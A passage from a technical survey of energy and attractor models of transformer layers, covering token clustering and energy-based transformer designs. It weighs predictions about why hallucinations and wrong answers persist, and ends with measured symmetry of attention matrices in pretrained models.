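H is highest when all the tokens coincide. In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any β. This happens because every trajectory ends at a stationary arrangement of H, and almost none end at a saddle. Every stationary arrangement other than full collapse is a saddle, because moving the tokens in some shared direction brings them closer together. On a circle, the proofs that Geshkovski and colleagues give or cite cover only β up to 1 and β above roughly n²/π².

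Collapse can also be explained more simply, without an energy. Each token moves towards a positively weighted average of the others, so if all the tokens start in one hemisphere, the outermost token can only move inwards. This argument works for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. It covers random starts when the dimension is at least the number of tokens, because the tokens then lie in a common hemisphere with probability 1.

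The case of two tokens on a circle shows why collapse can take so long. If the angle between them is θ, each token gives the other an attention weight of 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))), and the angle shrinks at a rate of 2 sin θ times that weight.

| Angle between the tokens | Closing speed at β = 1 | Closing speed at β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 9.9° per unit of time | 9.3° per unit of time |
| 90° | 30.8° per unit of time | 0.014° per unit of time |

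Raising β hardly affects tokens that are close together. But it makes two tokens at right angles each attend almost entirely to themselves, and they approach each other about 2,000 times more slowly. A larger set of tokens therefore forms a few clusters quickly and then seems to stop. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw the tokens pause in two clusters at β = 4 and in three at β = 9.

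They left open the problem of proving that such pauses are long. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, then proved that the tokens can stay near several clusters for an exponentially long time before they collapse. These clusters are metastable states in the ordinary sense. When time is suitably rescaled, H rises in steps. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so if the model describes one at all, the intermediate clusters matter more than the final collapse.

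The 2023 paper also looked for clusters in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, which reuses one set of weights at all 24 layers. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, more pairs of token vectors became nearly parallel with depth, and running the layer 48 times strengthened the effect. One prompt is a small sample, but clustering, the main prediction of the paper's mathematical model, appeared in a network that also has several heads and MLPs.

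### Clusters of tokens, not of answers

A cluster in this model is a group of tokens from one prompt whose vectors have become nearly equal, not a group of runs that give the same answer. Geshkovski and colleagues interpret the tokens' final positions as a distribution over possible next tokens, so a few clusters would mean a few likely next tokens. But a GPT-style model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's vector alone.

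The energy also does not distinguish between answers. Rotating all the tokens together leaves H unchanged, so every collapsed state has the same energy. If a push moves all the collapsed tokens by the same rotation, they stay in their new position. The attractor is therefore the set of all collapsed states rather than any single one, and almost every starting state is in its basin.

Other weights can single out particular end points. Let M be the product of the query and key matrices, so that the score between tokens i and j is xᵢ · Mxⱼ. Burger and colleagues study symmetric M with a value matrix equal to M or −M. If the eigenvalue of M with the largest absolute value is positive, H is highest when all the tokens sit at the same unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is also simple, there are two such end points, opposite each other, and they are the same for every prompt.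 Repulsion does not always spread the tokens out. If the smallest eigenvalue of M is negative, H is lowest when all the tokens sit at the same unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue.

### The conditions for an energy

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, list three constraints behind energies of this type:

- The weights are symmetric, typically with M equal to its own transpose and to the value matrix.
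- The layer has one head.
- The state changes continuously, whereas a real layer takes a finite step that can overshoot.

Ordinary training imposes none of these conditions. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, points out that the symmetry conditions fail for almost all matrices. In two dimensions, for example, M and the value matrix together have eight free entries, and the symmetry conditions reduce that to three.

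Tomihari and Karakida relax the first two constraints. Any M is the sum of a symmetric part S, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part K, which equals minus its transpose. Let U be the space spanned by the starting tokens. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a single head on the sphere and has three conditions: the value matrix equals S, S maps U into itself, and u · Kv = 0 for all u and v in U. Under these conditions

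E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · Mxⱼ)

never rises.

The last condition means that K does not affect the score of any pair of tokens, so the proposition permits only asymmetry that leaves these scores unchanged. If the starting tokens span the whole space, as they may with a long prompt in a small model, K must be zero and the original symmetry requirement applies again.

Proposition 4.2 covers several heads, but without the projection onto the sphere. Each head h has its own Mₕ and must satisfy the conditions above. Mₕ must also be a product U₁U₂ᵀ of two matrices whose columns are orthonormal, both within a head and across heads. With 512 dimensions and eight heads, each matrix has 32 columns, so each head works in 64 dimensions that it shares with no other head. The total energy is the sum of the heads' energies, and it falls because no head can raise another's.

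Together, the conditions are very restrictive. A form like u · Kₕv can vanish on at most half of a head's dimensions, so the starting tokens can span at most half of the model's space, which is 256 dimensions in this example.

| | Particle model | Proposition 4.1 | Proposition 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | One | One | Several, with no shared dimensions |
| Score matrix M | Symmetric | Asymmetry allowed if it affects no pair of tokens | The same, for each head |
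| Value matrix | M or −M | Symmetric part of M | Symmetric part of each head's M |
| Tokens kept on the sphere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |

Geshkovski and colleagues say the same techniques would prove their results in discrete time. But the value matrix still depends entirely on the score matrix in all three columns. Tomihari and Karakida also leave out MLPs, masking and positional encodings. The propositions extend the energy to a somewhat larger family of attention layers, but these are still far from a general transformer layer.

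### How a rotation rules out an energy

The simplest antisymmetric update is a rotation in the plane. Let Ω be the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and let each step multiply the state by I + Ω and rescale the result to length 1. From (1, 0), the first step gives (1, 1), which rescales to (0.71, 0.71). Every step turns the state by 45°, and the eighth returns it to (1, 0), so no energy can fall at every step. Without the rescaling, the state would turn by the same angle but also grow, and would be 16 times as long after eight steps.

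A weak antisymmetric part need not prevent convergence. Take the value matrix with rows (2, −ω) and (ω, 0), whose antisymmetric part has strength ω. A single token at angle φ on the circle then moves at the rate

dφ/dt = ω − sin 2φ.

If ω is below 1, the token stops at an angle where sin 2φ = ω. If ω is above 1, the right-hand side is always positive and the token circles forever.

When all the tokens coincide, every attention average equals their common vector, whatever the attention weights, so the cluster moves like a single token. For three tokens, Mireles James proves that such a cluster circles forever if the value matrix has complex eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues have a positive real part, nearby arrangements converge on this cycle for any score matrix and any β. Tokens can therefore cluster in a system with no strictly decreasing energy, so the clustering in ALBERT is not evidence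 that the network has one.

This result also shows that asymmetry in the value matrix matters more than asymmetry in the score matrix. Asymmetric scores change only the weights in an average, while an asymmetric value matrix can change the direction in which the average pulls. Burger and colleagues expect the symmetric part of the score matrix to determine the long-run behavior, and the hemisphere argument supports this when the value matrix is the identity.

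Mireles James also found strong numerical evidence of chaos with only three tokens, and coupled such systems into larger ones. In a system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 Lyapunov exponents computed were above 0.01, indicating that nearby trajectories separate in many directions. Mireles James chose the weights in these examples by hand, so they don't show whether training produces such dynamics.

### What the MLP block changes

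An MLP also lacks an energy in general. A hidden unit with input weights a and output weights w adds σ(a · x)w to the token x, where σ is the nonlinear function. The gradient of any function of a · x points along a, so this addition is a gradient only if w is a multiple of a. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) assumes that every hidden unit meets this condition. It then adds an MLP term to the interaction energy and studies the critical points of the sum, which are the arrangements of tokens that the combined update leaves unchanged.

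The MLP matters most when tokens repel one another. With attention alone and a very large number of tokens, the lowest-energy arrangement spreads them evenly over the sphere, and adding an MLP breaks up this spread. On a circle, with a ReLU nonlinearity (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the tokens can rest at only finitely many points for all but exceptional weights. For smooth nonlinearities, the same holds at every strictly stable critical point. In higher dimensions, the resting tokens cover no area of the sphere, and for typical weights they again gather at separate points.

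However, the tokens do not all gather at one point. At a stable critical point on a circle with large β, any group of neighbouring tokens spanning at most 1/(2√β) radians contains at most about 57% of all tokens.

When tokens attract one another, the MLP determines where they collapse. The combined energy is highest when all the tokens are at the point where the MLP's own term is highest. The end point can therefore depend on the MLP's weights, so this model comes closer to representing a stored fact than the attention-only model does. But this highest point is the same for every prompt. Tokens from different prompts could end at different points only if the energy had several local maxima, and the theorem does not link any of them to an answer.

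### Networks designed to have an energy

Instead of asking whether a standard layer has an energy, one can start from an energy and derive the layer. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, did this with an energy that has two parts. With gᵢ for the normalised token i, and qᵢ and kⱼ for queries and keys computed from the normalised tokens, it is

E = −(1/β) Σₕ Σᵢ log Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(β qᵢ · kⱼ) − Σᵢ Σₘ G(ξₘ · gᵢ).

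The sum over h covers the heads, each with its own queries and keys. The first part is low when each token's query matches another token's key. The second is low when the tokens align with learned memory vectors ξₘ. The network repeats one block, which moves each token by −α ∂E/∂gᵢ, where α is the step size.

The resulting block differs from a standard one in two ways. Each token enters E through both its query and its key, so the gradient contains a second softmax term that ordinary attention lacks. The second part of E gives an MLP whose output matrix must be the transpose of its input matrix, as *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* explains.

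The design suits tasks that involve filling in missing data, because it can adjust a masked token until it is consistent with the visible ones. For example, *Operator Learning for Reconstructing Flow Fields from Sparse Measurements* (2025) uses it to reconstruct fluid flows from measurements at only a few places.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2026), in *HYPER-SET*, use a different energy, partly to stop tokens from collapsing. Each head projects token i to a shorter vector zᵢ = Wᵀxᵢ, with one matrix W serving for queries, keys and values. The two parts of the energy are

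E_attention = (1/β) Σₕ Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β zᵢ · zⱼ),

E_feedforward = −½ Σᵢ Σₘ ReLU(dₘ · xᵢ)².

Lowering the first part of the energy pushes the tokens apart within each head's subspace, while lowering the second pulls them towards learned directions dₘ in the full space. The update alternates between steps that lower each part. The attention step subtracts two softmax averages, one normalised over rows and one over columns. The feedforward step adds D ReLU(Dᵀx), with a normalisation inside, where the columns of D are the directions dₘ. A small network sets the size of each step from the iteration number and the initial input.

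Hu and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary transformer and with Energy Transformer, each built from one repeated block. In the image tests, all three had about 2.4 million parameters. The table gives the share of Sudoku boards solved completely and the share of images classified correctly.

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Energy Transformer | HYPER-SET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 49.30% | Failed | 54.70% |
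| CIFAR-10 (10 image classes) | 89.90% | 76.39% | 90.11% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.89% | 50.60% | 63.41% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 69.44% | 36.68% | 70.16% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 66.94% | 34.24% | 62.76% |

On Sudoku, HYPER-SET had 5.2 million parameters and the ordinary transformer had 7.2 million. Doubling the iterations at test time from 24 to 48 raised their scores to 57.23% and 51.20%, respectively. HYPER-SET's energy fell during the iterations used in training and kept falling beyond them. It also fell steadily on CIFAR-10.

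The energy was measured to fall, but this isn't guaranteed, because the learned step sizes are not constrained to be positive. Much of the performance also depends on the step sizes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 81.45% with both fixed at 0.1, and to 25.81% with both fixed at 0.5. A falling energy also doesn't imply a correct answer, since more than 40% of the Sudoku boards were still wrong after 48 iterations.

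Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, put the energy in a different place. Their transformer receives a context x and a candidate prediction y, and outputs a single number E(x, y), which should be low when the two fit together. For text, y represents a probability distribution over the next token. It starts as random noise and improves by gradient descent,

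y_new = y − α ∇E(x, y),

where the gradient is with respect to y. Training runs several of these steps, compares the final prediction with the true next token, and adjusts the weights by differentiating through the whole descent. At test time the model can take more steps, or start from several random candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy.

Gladstone and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and reported perplexity, for which lower is better.

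| Text | Ordinary transformer | Energy-Based Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BigBench elementary maths | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BigBench Dyck (matching brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

Extra computation improved the energy-based model's perplexity by up to 29% on text unlike its training data. The ordinary transformer has no comparable way to spend more computation on one token. The energy-based model also beat a diffusion transformer, which removes noise in many small steps, at denoising images, with 1% as many forward passes. Its signal-to-noise score was 27.25 at the noise level used in training, compared with 26.58 for the diffusion transformer, and 23.29 compared with 19.56 at double that level.

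During pretraining, the method's performance improved up to 35% faster with scale than that of ordinary transformers. This figure compares rates of improvement, not performance at a given scale, and was measured on models of at most 800 million parameters. Each prediction also takes more computation than in an ordinary transformer. The method struggles when many different outputs are acceptable. Gladstone and colleagues suspect this is because their training method pushes the energy landscape towards a single valley around the true answer.

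### Why these designs are weak evidence about ordinary transformers

An Energy-Based Transformer assigns an energy E to a candidate prediction, which changes from one complete pass to the next. Within each pass, the transformer that computes E runs its layers in the usual way, and the results don't show whether its residual stream descends any energy. Gladstone and colleagues had to train their models from scratch because the design is incompatible with existing pretrained models.

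Energy Transformer and HYPER-SET have energies over token vectors, but they get them from tied weights, a repeated block and an altered attention formula. Their results show that a network with these restrictions can work well, not that training leads an unrestricted network to develop the same structure. If it did, imposing the restrictions should reduce accuracy only slightly, yet HYPER-SET scored about four percentage points below the ordinary transformer on ImageNet-1K. A wider version with 3.4 million parameters closed most of that gap.

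A further difficulty with models that generate text is that later tokens depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. *NRGPT* (2025) handles this by giving each token its own energy landscape, which depends on the states of other tokens, and applying one block repeatedly. It can learn nested arithmetic and model ordinary text. The paper also notes that nobody yet knew how to give the usual GPT design a well-defined energy.

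*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) stays closer to standard layers and interprets each attention or MLP part as one gradient step on an energy. It leaves convergence guarantees unclear for gated MLPs, in which one set of hidden values multiplies another. Even where this interpretation holds, a step that lowers one part's energy can raise the next part's, so no single quantity necessarily decreases through the whole stack.

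Tomihari and Karakida tested whether pushing a network towards descending an energy improves its accuracy. They trained attention networks, each made of one block repeated 16 times, to solve Sudoku. Adding a penalty that pushed the weights towards the symmetry in Proposition 4.2 lowered accuracy, and a single-head version based on Proposition 4.1 failed even on puzzles like those in training. HYPER-SET's better Sudoku result does not contradict this, because HYPER-SET has an MLP, a different attention formula and learned step sizes, any of which could explain the difference.

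The networks that solved Sudoku best had a largest Lyapunov exponent slightly above zero, around 0.1, and were sensitive to small changes in the starting state. Networks with symmetric, energy-based attention had negative exponents, as the theory predicts, but solved fewer puzzles.

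## What these models predict about wrong answers that persist

A wrong answer is stable if the model repeats it when it samples a new response, when the user rewords the question, when the model computes for longer, or when an experimenter slightly changes a hidden vector. Attractors could produce all four kinds of persistence, but so could simpler mechanisms.

An attractor can explain a wrong answer only if it produces that answer and the model's state is in its basin. The seven predictions below assume both conditions, and several need further assumptions.

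### Prediction 1: more computation does not repair the answer

If the update rule is deterministic and doesn't change, a state in the basin of a wrong answer stays there however long the rule runs. Every attractor account predicts this, because it follows from the definition of a basin. A state that settled at a wrong answer and later moved to the right one, without noise or new input, would refute the account, but an answer that changed before the state settled would not.

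The prediction that wrong answers persist assumes a fixed, deterministic update rule. A user's correction changes the input and therefore the rule. *Learning Attractor Dynamics for Generative Memory* (2018) retrieves memories by feeding each output back as the next query, and notes that sampling at each step would make the dynamics random. Noise can eventually move a state out of a wrong basin. In *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a small network repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. Failed runs stopped at stable wrong states, and adding noise to the starting answer helped the network escape them.

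In ordinary text generation, persistence has a simpler explanation, which is that every token the model writes becomes input for all later ones. A model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney" tends to continue with text about Sydney because that is what usually follows such a sentence. Kelly's *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper that proposes tests but reports no results, calls this autoregressive inertia. An experimenter could replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" while keeping the hidden vectors already computed for later tokens. If the model then continued as though the capital were Canberra, the written word would explain the persistence.

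A looped model outputs no text between repetitions, so this explanation does not apply to it. But its updates may shrink until the state stops wherever it happens to be, for instance because the learned step sizes shrink. Slightly perturbing the state distinguishes this from convergence to an attractor, because the state would return to an attractor but would stay displaced if the updates had faded.

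### Prediction 2: small pushes die out and larger ones cross a threshold

By definition, a state is at an attractor only if the difference between a pushed and an unpushed run shrinks when the push is small enough.

The second half holds only if there is another attractor in the direction of the push. A single, well-defined threshold also requires basins with simple shapes. *Basin Metamorphosis in Coupled Phase Oscillators* (2026) describes oscillators that descend an energy, yet most of each basin's volume lies in long tentacles extending from a central head. In such a system, increasing the size of a push can move the state out of a basin and then back into it, and the threshold may depend heavily on the push's direction.

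The output layer picks the highest-scoring token, so it can produce a threshold without any basin. When two runs choose the same token, most of the difference between them disappears, because they continue from the same text and only their cached vectors still differ. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that this rounding to tokens is why models can be perfectly accurate on short tasks. Testing for a basin therefore requires following the hidden vector before the model picks a token. A basin would already be shrinking the difference between the runs at that point, whereas an output threshold would leave it unchanged.

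### Prediction 3: the starting state decides between right and wrong

This prediction requires both a right and a wrong attractor for the same question, because with only a wrong attractor, every starting state would lead to a wrong answer. The prediction is false if widely separated starting states all lead to the same answer.

This is hard to test in an ordinary transformer, because the prompt determines the starting state. Resampling doesn't help, since all the runs start in the same state and differ only in their random draws. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) found that right and wrong runs of the same prompt usually separated at the first generated token. But each generated token becomes part of the model's next input, so a model without basins would show the same split.

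Experimenters can run the earlier test of blending two starting states on looped models that start from a random vector. They keep the question fixed and blend a start that leads to the right answer with one that leads to the wrong answer. If the output merely varies with the starting state, many end states should stay spread out between the two answers instead of gathering into two groups.

### Prediction 4: reworded questions end at the same wrong answer

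In a Hopfield network, a reworded question would be another starting state in the same basin. In a transformer, the prompt also feeds into the update at every layer, so rewording changes the update rule as well as the starting state. The prediction that a wrong answer will persist across rewordings therefore also assumes that the wrong attractor exists under every wording and that every wording starts in its basin.

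This prediction is hard to refute without an independent measure of the basin. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught a model invented codes. The model could recall the codes in other question formats when its training examples used 53 formats, but not when they all used the same one. They attribute the failure to shallow basins and the success to deep ones. Because this account can explain both outcomes, it predicts neither until someone measures the basins in advance. The prediction would then be refuted if a reworded question started inside the measured basin and got a different answer.

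The rival explanation is that the training data favour a common error. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), even strong models sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. A strong association between the topic and the textbook result would produce the same substitution under many wordings. Models can also fall back on their training even when the prompt supplies the relevant knowledge. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) traces this to feed-forward layers that fail to ground the supplied facts.

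Experimenters can use invented facts to separate the explanations, because they know how often each wrong answer appeared in training. If a model keeps giving a wrong answer that never appeared in training, even when the question is reworded, the answer's frequency can't be the reason. The experimenters would then have to check whether the hidden states from different wordings move closer together than is needed to produce the same token.

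### Prediction 5: errors blend similar memories or land on a neighbouring one

This prediction requires an associative memory in which similar patterns lie close together, and does not follow from attractors in general. In the earlier three-pattern example, two similar patterns shared an attractor near their average. Testing the prediction requires measuring how similar the memories are before looking at the errors. The prediction fails if wrong answers come from distant memories as often as from near ones.

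When Liang and colleagues asked about entities absent from training, some of the wrong codes matched stored ones. About 16% of these matches were to the nearest stored entity, which is far more than random matching would give with 1,600 entities, but too few for recall of the nearest memory to explain most of the errors.

Any function that varies smoothly with its input will also confuse similar inputs. And a wrong answer can resemble the right one without being a neighbouring memory. In an example from Raju and Netrapalli, a model added 9627541239 and 2928938366 and answered 12556479065 instead of 12556479605. Only two adjacent digits are swapped, but the model is very unlikely to have stored either answer.

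Blends are easier to diagnose because an experimenter can vary the query and see whether the blend changes with it. A single weighted average changes gradually as the query changes, whereas a blended attractor stays the same over a range of queries.

### Prediction 6: leaving a wrong basin may be harder than entering it

Whether a wrong answer's basin is harder to leave than to enter depends on where the boundary lies. Suppose the wrong attractor is at 0 on a line, the right one is at 1, and the boundary is at 0.7. Leaving the wrong basin then takes a push of more than 0.7 from its attractor, while entering it from the right attractor takes a push of more than 0.3. With the boundary at 0.5 the two are equal, and with the boundary at 0.3 the wrong basin is easier to leave than to enter. An attractor account that does not specify the basins' sizes is compatible with all three results, so comparing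 the two pushes can only test an account that fixes the boundary in advance.

Kelly proposes dividing the smallest push that takes a model out of a behavioural mode, such as apologising, by the smallest push that takes it in. Kelly expects attractors to give ratios above 1 for all kinds of modes, with gradual entry and abrupt exit. But basins don't always give ratios above 1 for every mode. With only two basins, leaving one means entering the other, so their ratios are reciprocals. In the example, the wrong answer's ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, the right answer's is about 0.43, and both crossings are abrupt.

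Akarlar reports an asymmetry of this kind. Patching a hidden vector from a wrong run into a right one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse patch corrected at most 33.3%. The rival explanation is that a question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones, so almost any damage can spoil a right answer but is very unlikely to repair a wrong one. If patching in unrelated vectors of similar size spoiled right answers just as often, the asymmetry would not be evidence for a wrong basin. Training could also reinforce some modes more than others, so Kelly suggests starting with modes such as verbosity, which safety training has presumably not reinforced in one direction.

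Kelly considers path dependence the best test. Two runs show it if they reach the same behaviour in matching contexts by different routes, but one is harder to shift away from it than the other. However, a transformer computes its hidden vectors from the text and the weights, so two ordinary runs with identical text are in identical states. They can differ only if an earlier intervention left different cached vectors for the same text. Even then, the route affects what happens next only through the present state.

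### Prediction 7: low energy or high confidence does not imply correctness

In the four-unit network, the reversed pattern has exactly the same energy as the stored one. More generally, as lukstafi points out in the blog essay *The Given and the Found*, reaching a fixed point shows that an answer is consistent with the learned rule, but that rule can be wrong. Any account that allows wrong attractors as deep as the right ones predicts that low energy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. This prediction would fail if every low-energy answer were correct. A single deep wrong attractor is enough to confirm it, so it only weakly supports the account as a whole.

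The prediction also depends on how "energy" is defined. *HalluSAE* (2026) defines it as the squared distance from a "truth attractor" in a space of learned features, so low energy means closeness to the truth by definition.

The claim about confidence also assumes that a deep basin produces a confident output. Softmax can produce one without a basin. If the best token's score exceeds the next one's by 10, their odds are about 22,000 to 1, regardless of whether the hidden state settled into a basin. Liang and colleagues themselves attribute confident errors to this saturation. In their account, training widens the gaps between scores, and the output layer applies the same wide gaps to unfamiliar questions.

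Two other explanations concern learning. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory must give some non-facts the same high scores as facts, and finds this pattern in a small two-layer transformer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models make overconfident predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as they learn facts about particular individuals. Researchers could test whether deep basins cause this confidence by perturbing the hidden state during confident and hesitant errors. If they do, the state should return to the same wrong answer after larger perturbations when the error is confident, whereas saturation alone predicts no such difference.

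### Accumulating errors as a complete alternative

Most of these rival explanations cover a single prediction. Raju and Netrapalli offer a quantitative model of errors that needs no attractor. It applies to long, repetitive tasks with a definite answer and a small set of symbols, such as arithmetic or reversing a list. It makes four assumptions:

- The language model behaves like a smaller transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of one that solves the task perfectly.
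- It outputs a wrong token when the resulting error in its final vector exceeds a threshold τ.
- Across inputs, the largest error during a task has independent Gaussian components in q directions.
- The variance of each component is σ²c², where c is the length of the task.

The accuracy a is the probability that the sum of the q squared components stays below τ². With r = qσ²/τ²,

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

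where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, the same integral stopped at its second argument. Only r, a kind of noise rate, and q, the number of plausible directions of error, vary with the prompt and the model.

For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The following table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with a model that makes an independent error on about 0.46% of tokens, a rate chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

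| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Accumulating errors produce a long plateau followed by a steep fall, which could easily look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, whereas the formula for independent errors did not. The formula for accumulating errors failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, but it fitted when the prompt prescribed a specific algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli therefore suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

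They also tried to reduce the errors directly by having Flash rewrite the numbers in multiplication problems as polynomials, so that every digit carried a label for its place. Flash then outperformed Pro, which had an ordinary prompt. This supports the idea that errors come from attention to the wrong tokens, although the labels may help for other reasons. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because the tests compare accuracies and do not measure the error vectors. The tests also do not determine how errors add up. A variance proportional to c, which uncorrelated errors would give, fitted about as well but needed values of q that are harder to interpret.

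The model can explain some persistent errors. Its Gaussian distribution describes variation across inputs, not random variation between attempts at the same input, so the slightly wrong parameters could produce the same wrong sum on every attempt. But r and q can change with the prompt, so the model does not explain why an error would persist when the prompt is reworded.

An experimenter could test this explanation against an attractor by adding a small error to a hidden vector early in a long calculation and comparing the run with an unaltered one. An attractor at the current answer would shrink the difference between the runs, whereas in the accumulation model only the choice of a token would shrink it.

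### Capture, absence or a sharp minimum

Researchers now use the vocabulary of attractors for three incompatible claims about hallucinations, meaning fluent outputs that are false or unsupported.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, describe a hallucination as capture by a basin. At each layer, they average the hidden states produced by uninformative prompts such as "Hello", and define the basin as a ball around that average. They prove that a state inside the ball stays there as long as every layer in a block shrinks its distance to the layer's average. If each layer shrinks the distance by 20%, ten layers reduce it to about 11% of its original value. But the theorem assumes this contraction, which an experiment would need to establish. The definition also requires all states in the ball to give the same output regardless of context. This fits a generic answer better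 than a specific false date, although they allow several basins for common misconceptions. Akarlar also argues for capture, but by a basin that belongs to the wrong continuation of a particular prompt.

Liang and colleagues describe a hallucination as the absence of a basin. In their account, the facts a model has learned are attractors, and a question about anything else leaves the state wandering among them. But in one of their tests, the state ended in the basin of a stored entity for 31 of 60 questions about unknown entities, which is capture in the ordinary sense of the word.

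Awadhiya's *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* proposes that correct chains of reasoning lie in deep, wide basins and hallucinations in "sharp, unstable local minima". The phrase is puzzling if taken literally, because a minimum is normally stable when a state moves continuously downhill. *TRE* (2026) notes, for a different kind of language model, that a stationary point is not a minimum if the energy curves downward from it in some direction. "Unstable" could instead mean that noise soon drives the state out, or that the steps are too large. On the energy ½λx², a gradient step of size γ multiplies x by 1 − γλ. With γ = 1 and λ = 3, that factor is −2, so each step doubles the distance from the minimum.

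*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) also links stubborn hallucinations to sharp minima. It defines a stubborn hallucination as a wrong prediction whose output probabilities barely change when small noise is added to the input. But the minima are those of the training loss as a function of the weights, so their sharpness does not determine whether a hidden state returns after it is perturbed.

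If the three claims concern the same hidden states and the same update rule, they predict different results.

| Claim | After a small push | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by a basin | The state returns | The same wrong answer, if the new state is still in the basin |
| Absence of a basin | The state has no attractor to return to | The answer may easily change |
| Sharp, unstable minimum | The state returns only after a very small push, if at all | The answer may easily change |

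Akarlar and Awadhiya also disagree about right answers. Akarlar considers them easier to disturb than wrong ones, whereas the wide basins Awadhiya describes should make them harder to disturb. They may disagree partly because the work covers different kinds of errors. Liang and colleagues define hallucination by facts the model never learned, while Awadhiya studies failed mathematical reasoning. A fair comparison would apply pushes of the same sizes to right and wrong answers from one model, separate errors about unknown facts from misconceptions and reasoning errors, and record how often each state returns to where it was before the push.

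## Measurements on trained transformers

Attractors can explain wrong answers only if trained transformers have attractors. Researchers have looked for them in the weights, in how fast small differences between hidden states grow or shrink, and in where the states of different tokens and prompts end up. These measurements test the assumptions behind the theory, though few of them involve right and wrong answers.

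### How symmetric trained attention is

The energy for an attention layer needs a symmetric score matrix M (the product of the query and key matrices), or at least one whose asymmetry affects no pair of tokens. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured how close pretrained models come to this. They split M into its symmetric part S and its antisymmetric part K and compared the two:

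s = (|S|² − |K|²) / |M|²,

where |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one. A large random matrix scores about 0, because its two parts are about equally large. The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2, although the paper puts the maximum at 1. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it does affect what a single score means. BERT-base's score of 0.51 puts about 76% of |M|² in the symmetric part without the factor, and about 63% with it.

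A second score, for directionality, compares long rows with long columns. Let r be the total length of the rows that are unusually long for that matrix, and c the same total for the columns. The score is

d = (r − c) / (r + c),

so it is −1 if only columns stand out. Column k of M multiplies the k-th component of the token that receives attention. A long column therefore means that a single component of that token strongly affects the scores.

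The table gives medians over each model's layers. Encoders such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas decoders such as GPT-2 learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | Encoder | 0.59 | −0.24 |
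| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | Decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Decoder | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Encoders are clearly more symmetric than decoders overall, though ModernBERT scores about the same as the more symmetric decoders. The difference in directionality is less reliable. A tiny BERT encoder has the most negative directionality score, −0.79, and the paper lists Llama 3 8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

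Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference in symmetry to the training objective. When a model learns to predict token i from token j, the gradient step adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to M. Learning to predict j from i adds a multiple of the transpose, xⱼxᵢᵀ. If the two multiples are similar, the sum of the two terms is nearly symmetric. An encoder can learn in both directions, but a decoder only predicts later tokens from earlier ones. The argument assumes that the multiples are similar, and it covers only pairs in which the model predicts both tokens. With the usual 15% of tokens hidden, these are about 15% of the pairs that contribute to an update.

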